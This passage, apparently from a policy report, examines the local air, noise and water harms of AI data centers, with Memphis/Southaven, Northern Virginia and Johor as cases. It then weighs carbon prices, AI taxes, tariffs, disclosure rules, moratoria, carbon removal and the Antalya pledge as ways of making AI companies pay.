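Satellites measure the total nitrogen dioxide throughout the lower atmosphere, so they can't show exactly how much people breathe. Qiang and colleagues calculated that the turbines emit about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and tracked them with an air quality model. They estimated that this pollution causes about 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 based on a newer study of how deadly fine particles are. Both estimates cover only the particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They omit ozone, particles the turbines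 emit directly, and asthma in children.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the lawsuit's much higher figure of over 5,000 US tons (about 4,500 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides a year. That is probably what the turbines could emit if they all ran at full capacity, whereas the satellite researchers estimated how much they actually run.

About 98% of the nitrogen oxides come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a device that turns these gases into nitrogen and water. Fitting it to those turbines would prevent 88% of the deaths. The company already has it on 14 of the mobile turbines, so it is clearly practical. But on a new turbine, the health benefits take nine or ten years to exceed the cost, and regulators approve temporary turbines for only a year or two at a time. A turbine can therefore move from site to site for decades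 without staying anywhere long enough for regulators to require the device. Mississippi has even less reason to require it, since 82% of the estimated deaths occur in other states.

Grid power would also have harmed people's health. Counting sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines do about as much health damage per megawatt-hour as extra power from the regional grid, some of which would come from coal. They would do less if every turbine had catalytic reduction. People in Southaven and south Memphis have good reason to object to these turbines, but the case against them rests mostly on missing pollution controls and permits, and it doesn't show that onsite gas is always worse for health than grid power.

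The neighbors also have to put up with noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant in Southaven, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake at night. The company has built a $7 million sound wall, but it hasn't helped much. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move.

### Who lives near data centers

About 116,000 people, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a marked rise in nitrogen dioxide. They are poorer than people in the surrounding counties and more likely to be Black.

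| Area | Black residents (non-Hispanic) | Residents below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Area of raised nitrogen dioxide | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee (includes Memphis) | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi (includes Southaven) | 33% | 10% |

But Memphis isn't typical. The world's largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia, much of it in Loudoun County, one of the richest counties in America. Han and colleagues estimate that the places harmed most by Virginia's backup generators include Fairfax City, Falls Church and Montgomery County, all prosperous suburbs of Washington. Companies put many data centers in Northern Virginia because the fiber-optic cables and customers were there.

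The power plants that supply data centers are often located elsewhere. A family in a West Virginia coal county may breathe more pollution because of Northern Virginia's data centers than a family living within sight of one, yet it gets no benefit from the property tax the data centers pay. Counting only the people who live near data centers misses families like this. The Memphis case shows that AI's pollution can fall mainly on poor Black neighborhoods, but finding out how often this happens would require a national study that traces the pollution from each power plant.

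### Water for cooling and water for power

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat per liter. If the 100-megawatt site removed all the heat from its computing equipment this way, it would evaporate about 2.8 million liters a day, roughly what 2,500 American homes use. Most sites use less, because they can cool with outside air in mild weather or circulate the same water in a closed loop. Closed loops with dry coolers need very little water but more electricity, especially in hot places.

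Power plants use water too. Most coal, gas and nuclear plants boil it to drive turbines and evaporate more to cool the steam. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams also lose water to evaporation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers evaporated about 66 billion liters on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity used around 800 billion. Wind and solar power use almost none, so a cleaner grid would also save most of the water used to generate electricity.

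Figures for a single prompt differ mainly because some include only the water used for cooling on site. Google's figure for its median Gemini prompt, 0.26 milliliters or about five drops, is one of these. At the laboratory's national rate, power plants would add about another milliliter. Mistral reports 45 milliliters for a page-long answer, but its figure includes the water used to generate the electricity and make the hardware. A well-known 2023 estimate, that a chatbot uses half a liter of water every 10 to 50 answers, also included power plants and was for a much older model.

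Five drops of water are too little to worry about. Agents use more water, just as they use more electricity. At the same rates, one of Hausfather's agent prompts would use nearly a liter, most of it at power plants.

The national total is small too. The 66 billion liters that data centers evaporated on site are less than half a day's supply from America's public water systems. Xiao and colleagues project that American AI servers could account for 731 to 1,125 billion liters a year by 2030, but most of that water would again be used at power plants spread across the country.

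A town can still run short of water, because water use, unlike carbon dioxide emissions, mainly affects the place where it happens. In The Dalles, a small Oregon city, Google's data centers used about 1.3 billion liters in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. A 2025 Bloomberg analysis found that about two-thirds of the American data centers built or planned since 2022 are in places already under water stress.

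The timing of water use matters as well as the place. Data centers evaporate the most water on the hottest afternoons, when other demand for water is also high, and a town has to build its pipes and treatment works for those days. Suppose a data center averages 1 million liters a day but needs 5 million in a heat wave. It may use little water over the year compared with local farms, but the town still has to find 5 million liters of daily capacity for it or leave other people short. The title of *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, refers to this contrast between total use and peak demand.

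Companies can often reduce a data center's water use on site by paying more for cooling. In Santiago, Chile, residents objected to a Google data center that would have drawn heavily on groundwater during a long drought. After an environmental court ordered a new review in 2024, Google said it would switch to air cooling. If dry cooling takes 10% more electricity, American power plants use about 0.45 liters more water for each kilowatt-hour of computing, but the data center can save up to 1.5 liters on site. That is usually worthwhile in a desert, though it adds to emissions unless the extra power is clean.

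### Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has become one of the fastest-growing data center markets in Asia. This is partly because Singapore, short of land and power, stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since approved only a few. According to Malaysia's water regulator, data centers in Johor and two other states asked for about 808 million liters of water a day in total, but only 142 million were available for them. In late 2025 Johor said it would stop approving the kinds of data center that use the most water.

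Much of the computing in Johor's data centers serves people abroad, while the water comes from local rivers and much of the electricity from coal and gas. Johor's people have had some say in this through their government, which invited the industry in for the investment and has now turned some of it away. Few researchers have measured air pollution or electricity bills around data centers there, or in most other countries outside North America and Europe, so nobody can yet make an estimate like the one for Southaven.

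### What host communities get in return

Tax revenue is the largest local benefit of data centers. A county can collect a lot of tax on their expensive equipment and spend little on services for them, since they add no pupils to its schools. Data centers supply about a third of Loudoun County's general revenue, which has let the county keep homeowners' property taxes lower. For a typical family there, the tax saving is probably worth more than the cost of the health damage, though people with asthma may still be worse off.

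States often give much of the money back. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the same legislative study that looked at electricity bills. A county can therefore gain much more than the state's taxpayers as a whole.

The jobs are mostly temporary. The Virginia study found that a typical large data center employs up to 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. Electricians and builders can find steady work where companies keep building data centers, as they have in Northern Virginia for years. A town that gets a single site will lose most of the jobs when construction ends.

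Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, claims that xAI's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers (Our Tupelo). He may be right about rates, since a company that generates its own power puts less strain on the grid. His promise about jobs is doubtful if he means permanent ones. Memphis will collect some tax from the data center, but people downwind in the rest of Tennessee and beyond get no share of what the power plant pays to Mississippi.

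Many voters seem to have decided that data centers do more harm than good. Harress reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in several parts of the United States overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and related measures.

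## Ways of making AI companies pay

Governments can charge AI companies for their carbon emissions, their computing or the power lines they need, and can set conditions on what they build. Each measure protects only some of the people harmed by AI's energy use, and a rule that keeps household bills down can increase emissions.

### A price on carbon

A government can put a price on carbon by taxing each tonne of emissions or, as the EU does, by capping total emissions and letting companies trade allowances. A carbon price mainly protects later generations and people in other countries.

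A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. At the American average of 341 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, it causes about 3 million tonnes a year. A charge set at EPA's value of $190 a tonne would come to about $570 million a year, or 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. EPA's higher value for 2026 emissions would raise it to 7.3 cents.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including buildings and running costs. The total is $13 billion if the chips last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, which Epoch assumes runs at 71% of capacity. With cooling and other overhead, the site would use about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, so the carbon charge would be about $460 million. That would raise the site's electricity bill by 78% but its total costs by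 only 5.4%.

Such a charge would hardly slow AI's growth. If companies passed it on in full and customers cut their use by 1% for every 1% rise in price, use would fall by about 5%. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by that much every seven weeks in 2025.

The choice of power supply would change much more. The charge would be 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for power from a typical gas plant and 19 cents for power from a coal plant, so an AI company would save money by buying clean power that cost up to 7.6 cents more than gas power. Buying largely clean power would cut the charge by about 90%. A carbon price could also determine what developers build in the 2030s, since Rhodium Group finds that solar and wind provide most of the new capacity in 2035 if market conditions favor them, but gas does if it is cheap.

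Even with a carbon price, a company would probably start with gas power rather than wait for clean power. If a gigawatt of chips sat idle for a year, the company would lose nearly $8 billion, as much as 15 years of carbon charges on gas power. But the charge would give it a reason it doesn't have now to switch once clean power was available.

Power plants in a group of northeastern US states already pay for carbon under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which caps their emissions. Energy Connects' *AI Boom to Add Hidden Extra Cost to Northeast US Power Bills* (2026) reports that the price of an allowance jumped 31% in a week to $47.56 per US ton, or about $52 per tonne. Traders expected Virginia, which has many data centers, to rejoin in July and increase demand for allowances.

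At that price, a gas plant pays about 2.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Where gas plants set the market price, all customers may pay that much more, or roughly $225 a year for an average American home. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, says the carbon market is probably the most efficient way for Virginia to cut power plant emissions, but warns that rejoining it could sharply raise electricity rates. States can use the money from selling allowances to reduce bills, so the cost to households depends partly on how states spend that money.

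Yglesias's carbon tax would spare households by applying only to data centers, but the government would have to decide which emissions each data center caused. At $190 a tonne, Microsoft would owe about $1.9 billion for its 2024 financial year under location-based accounting but less than $60 million under market-based accounting. A tax on power plants would avoid this problem because it would apply to the fuel they burn.

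A carbon price also does little about noise, local water shortages or the cost of new power lines. It usually reduces air pollution, but a company could pay the charge and keep running dirty turbines near a school.

### Taxes on AI and computing

Other proposals would tax AI itself. Faivre and Cen compare taxes on the tokens customers buy, the computing time companies rent, and the electricity and water data centers use.

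A token tax misses most of the electricity used to develop models, because developers don't sell the tokens they process in experiments. A tax on rented computing covers training, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centers. An electricity tax covers both developing models and running them for customers, and the electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

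In 2024 Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund, proposed a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers to account for climate damage and air pollution. The table compares this tax with the carbon price for a site that draws one gigawatt all year.

| Power supply | Emissions, million tonnes | Carbon price of $190 a tonne | Electricity tax of 5.2 cents |
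|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8.8 | $1,660 million | $460 million |
| Gas | 3.5 | $670 million | $460 million |
| US average | 3.0 | $570 million | $460 million |
| 90% cleaner than average | 0.3 | $57 million | $460 million |

The electricity tax is equivalent to $52 per tonne of emissions for the coal-powered site and about $1,500 for the cleanest one. It gives a company a reason to use less electricity but no reason to buy cleaner electricity.

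A tax on computing is even less targeted. A site's emissions depend on how much computing it does, how efficient its chips and cooling are, and how its electricity is generated. A tax on each calculation gives companies a reason to do fewer calculations, but not to improve cooling or switch from coal to wind. A carbon price gives them a reason to do all of these, so it can cut emissions by the same amount at a lower cost and with less effect on useful work.

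A tax on AI makes more sense if the aim is to raise money. Faivre and Cen suggest using the revenue for grid upgrades, help with household bills or government oversight of AI, but point out that the money may not reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them. They note that the US Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

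Governments could also stop subsidizing data centers. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them. Ending the tax breaks would mainly benefit state taxpayers, who now pay for them.

### Cap-and-trade for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that a flat electricity tax penalizes data centers that use clean power and encourages companies to relocate. They propose giving AI companies free, tradable allowances for the power they use in inference:

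*allowances = computing done × benchmark × assistance factor*

The benchmark is a standard amount of power per calculation. The regulator can raise the assistance factor for companies that use clean energy and lower it for those that rely on fossil fuels. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that limiting it would harm research.

Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computing, and the benchmark allows one megawatt-hour for each unit. Both receive 1,000 allowances. The more efficient company uses 800 megawatt-hours and sells its 200 spare allowances to the other, which uses 1,200. Both have a reason to become more efficient.

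However, the scheme doesn't cap total electricity use. If both companies double their computing the next year, they receive twice as many allowances and can use twice as much electricity. Bornstein and Bedi leave output uncapped to give companies less reason to move abroad. They criticize credit-based permit systems for allowing total emissions to rise, but their own scheme has the same weakness.

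They also offer a proof that the scheme would reduce computing. In their model, a company keeps adding calculations until the gain from one more no longer covers its cost. Under one assumption the model allows, the amount of computing is proportional to 1/√*a* without the scheme and 1/√(*a* + *b*) with it, where *a* is the ordinary cost of a calculation and *b* is the price of an allowance for it. If *a* and *b* are equal, computing falls by 29%.

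In the proof, each company's allowances are fixed, but under the proposed formula a company receives more of them when it does more computing. A company exactly at the benchmark would receive enough to cover any extra computing, so it would have no reason to do less. A more efficient company could sell its surplus allowances, so it would profit from doing more. Setting allowances based on past output would only delay these effects.

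The scheme would probably speed up efficiency gains, and smaller companies could earn money by selling allowances. It would protect the people harmed by AI's emissions only if efficiency improved faster than computing grew, which hasn't happened recently.

### Electricity tariffs for large users

Special tariffs for very large customers mainly protect other customers on the same grid. Under these tariffs, a data center that asks for a large connection has to keep paying even if it uses less power than planned. In Ohio, large data centers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, according to Faivre and Cen.

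In the earlier example of a data center that never opens, the other customers' fixed costs rise to $120 per megawatt-hour. If the data center had agreed to cover the utility's full $200 million a year, with a minimum payment of 85%, it would still owe $170 million a year, and the other customers would pay $103 per megawatt-hour.

The protection has limits. A power line can last 40 years, so other customers may have to pay for it after a 12-year contract ends. A company that goes bankrupt may not pay at all, unless the utility has asked for collateral. A tariff also doesn't stop data centers from raising the price of capacity across a whole region, as in PJM.

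Some regulators offer faster connections to data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. This can postpone the need for new power plants and lines. MIT CPC's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) finds that flexible timing can lower costs but may increase emissions. That could happen if data centers moved work to hours when cheap coal plants had spare capacity.

A perfect tariff would keep the data center from affecting household bills. But the one-gigawatt site would still emit 3 million tonnes a year, later generations would receive nothing for the $570 million of damage, and the air near the site would be no cleaner.

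### Promises to cover higher bills

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic promised in February to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

Paying for a new power line is fairly simple, because the utility knows what it cost. Price increases are harder to cover, because someone has to estimate what the price would have been without the data centers and divide the increase among the companies responsible.

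In the earlier capacity auction example, 5 gigawatts of data centers raise everyone else's payments by $20 million a day. Covering that increase would cost about $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt, three times the carbon charge on Epoch's gigawatt, so a company may be tempted to choose a method that gives a much lower figure.

Regulators can enforce a tariff, but customers may be unable to enforce a promise. Entergy's retreat in Louisiana shows why enforcement matters. Promises about bills may also leave out emissions, as Anthropic's plans for gas power show.

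### Requirements for new clean power

Requiring data centers to supply new clean power can protect both the climate and people who live near fossil fuel plants. The requirement works best if the clean power plants would not otherwise be built, supply the same grid, and produce power when the data center needs it. *Data center growth threatens state climate goals* (Sanchez, 2026) describes proposals by state lawmakers to require data centers to supply their own clean power or to reward them for doing so.

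Many proposals would require only new power, whatever its source. The Clean Energy Group (2026), a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, found that some of these "bring your own power" proposals included only minor clean energy measures, such as incentives for roofs that could later hold solar panels. A data center can meet this kind of requirement with gas turbines. That may keep other people's bills down, but the turbines pollute the air and add to greenhouse gas emissions for as long as they run.

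Few developers could meet a strict clean power requirement quickly, because new plants and grid connections take years. Until about 2030, such a rule would therefore act partly as a limit on the number of new data centers. It would not affect existing sites unless the law covered them.

### Disclosure rules

Disclosure doesn't compensate anyone, but some of the other measures depend on it. For example, regulators can't check a clean power claim without site data.

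EU law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and share of renewable energy every year. But the EU's public database shows only combined figures, and companies can withhold details of individual sites as business secrets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy use, but they only have to give this information to regulators on request.

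A 2023 California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose their emissions. The companies report company-wide totals, which don't show how much a particular data center emits or how much of the total comes from AI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants states to stop developers from treating energy use, water use, onsite emissions and the value of their tax breaks as trade secrets. Companies can reasonably object that detailed power data might show how much computing they have. Annual figures for each site would reveal much less than hourly ones and would still help people living nearby.

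### Stopping construction

A moratorium on building data centers protects people near a planned site from noise and pollution, and people on the same grid from the data center's costs. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to halt data center construction across the United States. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, expects the bill to fail in Congress or the president to veto it. State and local bans have a better chance, as the November votes showed.

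A short moratorium on new data centers can give a utility time to write a tariff before it signs long-term contracts. But it doesn't reduce emissions from data centers that are already running, and it blocks sites powered by new wind farms as well as those powered by gas turbines.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, opposes restricting any one category of electricity demand. It wants governments to speed up grid connections for housing, hospitals, clean energy and data centers. It also says forecasts based on connection requests exaggerate data center demand because many requests are speculative or duplicated. Faster connections would help clean power, but without a carbon price they could also help more gas plants open.

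### Buying carbon removal

Carbon removal is the only one of these measures that could undo the harm to future generations from carbon dioxide already in the air. A company might pay for tree planting or for machines that extract the gas so it can be stored underground. The storage has to last thousands of years to match the lifetime of the emissions, but a forest can burn down within decades.

Lasting carbon removal is expensive and scarce. Offsetting the one-gigawatt site's 3 million tonnes would cost $1.5 billion a year at $500 a tonne, which is around the low end of what companies have paid for direct capture from the air. The 2024 *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report estimated that all the newer methods together removed only about 1.3 million tonnes a year worldwide, less than half of what this site would emit.

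Early purchases of carbon removal can help make new methods cheaper, so they may be worth more than the tonnes they remove. But a company that buys gas turbines now and promises removal later is relying on an industry that isn't yet large enough. Anthropic has promised to invest in removal to "help address emissions", but that doesn't commit it to removing every tonne. Removal also doesn't help people who live near the turbines.

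### The Antalya pledge

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which Turkey and the ITU launched, is a voluntary commitment to build and power AI infrastructure sustainably, use AI responsibly throughout its life, support the assessment and reporting of its environmental impact, and fund its use against climate change, particularly in developing countries. One example it gives of sustainable infrastructure practice is allocating the cost of grid upgrades "appropriately".

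ITU (2026) says signatories commit to "measurable actions" and that yearly reviews until 2030 will ensure accountability. But the pledge sets no emissions limits or penalties, and it says its aims "create no new obligations". Governments can tick boxes for extra commitments, such as gradually requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission energy, but a tick only indicates their "interest and priorities".

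Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) reported 80 endorsements of the Antalya AI Commitment and 271 specific commitments on the morning of its launch. Turkey's industry minister said the country wants at least one gigawatt of data center capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources. If gas supplied the other 40%, each gigawatt of capacity running all year would still emit about 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

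The pledge had 90 endorsements by the launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Only nine came from countries, all small except South Korea. Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. The United States did not attend the talks. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but said it aimed to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If its electricity use tripled over that period, its emissions from electricity would rise by 5% even if it met that target.

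In World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky welcomes the pledge's direction but criticizes it for lacking accountability and for not committing signatories to consult communities or protect their air and water. He wants AI companies to power data centers with clean energy, disclose their energy and water use, and pay for their own grid upgrades. More countries and companies can join the pledge until COP32 in late 2027, but they would still decide for themselves what to do.

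### Who finally pays

The company that receives the bill may not be the one that bears the cost. In a competitive market, the customers' share of a new charge is roughly

*supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)*

The supply response is the percentage change in the quantity companies supply when the price changes by 1%, and the demand response is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy. If supply responds twice as strongly as demand, customers pay two-thirds of the charge through higher prices.

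A shortage of chips and power currently limits how much AI companies can sell. If they already charge as much as customers will pay for that limited supply, they can't easily add a carbon charge to the price, so their shareholders bear most of it. Over several years, though, companies can respond by building fewer data centers, which makes AI scarcer and more expensive for customers.

Suppliers may pay part of the charge too. A company that expects to pay $460 million a year for carbon has less to spend on chips, land and gas turbines. A chip maker with high profit margins could cut its prices and still make money, but it may not need to cut them much at the moment because AI companies are competing for scarce chips. Owners of coal plants would also lose money if AI companies bought cleaner power.

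Passing the charge on to customers can be fair, because they benefit from the computing and can decide whether it is worth the full cost. The charge is harder to defend if a small company has to pay more while a large one negotiates an exemption. Faivre and Cen warn that well-funded AI companies may lobby for rules that protect them and shift the cost to smaller firms and users.

Whoever pays, the people harmed by the emissions don't automatically receive the money. If a government uses carbon revenue to cut today's taxes, later generations benefit from lower emissions but aren't compensated for the damage that remains. The government could compensate them by investing the revenue in a fund for them, or by giving it now to countries that need flood defenses.

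### Whether strict rules move data centers to dirtier grids

A common objection to all these measures is that companies will build somewhere else. MasterResource predicts that if some states ban data centers, developers will move to states that accept onsite gas plants. Electricity can also cross state lines. An expert warned in an Energy News Network article (2023) that if Virginia imported more power, some of it might come from states that don't cap carbon emissions.

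Singapore's halt on new data centers is the clearest real case of a restriction helping to move computing to a dirtier grid. It sent many data centers to Johor, where coal supplies much of the electricity, while Singapore gets nearly all of its electricity from gas. Johor's cheaper land also contributed to its growth.

Models suggest that relocating data centers could raise or lower emissions, depending on where they move. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models moving the world's data centers to cheaper locations. Moving capacity from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but moving it from the United States to Canada saves 54.4 million, and moving it from central and western Europe to the Nordic countries saves 20.9 million. Moves in the model depend on land, water, network connections and other costs, so it shows how relocation could affect emissions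 but not how companies would react to strict rules.

American companies often build data centers on dirty grids even when they have no strict rules to avoid. *CATS* (2026) examined 54 American data centers and found them spread across clean and dirty grids, with a third in the dirtiest group. In Europe, where power plants pay for carbon, more than half of new data centers were on low-carbon grids. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that carbon pricing mainly drives data centers to dirtier places, though it doesn't prove that the carbon price attracted them to cleaner ones.

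The risk that companies will move depends on the measure. A company can avoid most of a carbon price by buying clean power where it already operates, but it can avoid a moratorium only by leaving. A flat electricity tax gives even a company with clean power a reason to move. Governments could reduce the risk by adopting similar rules or by taxing AI services where the customers are. The EU already charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement abroad, but it has no such charge for computing.
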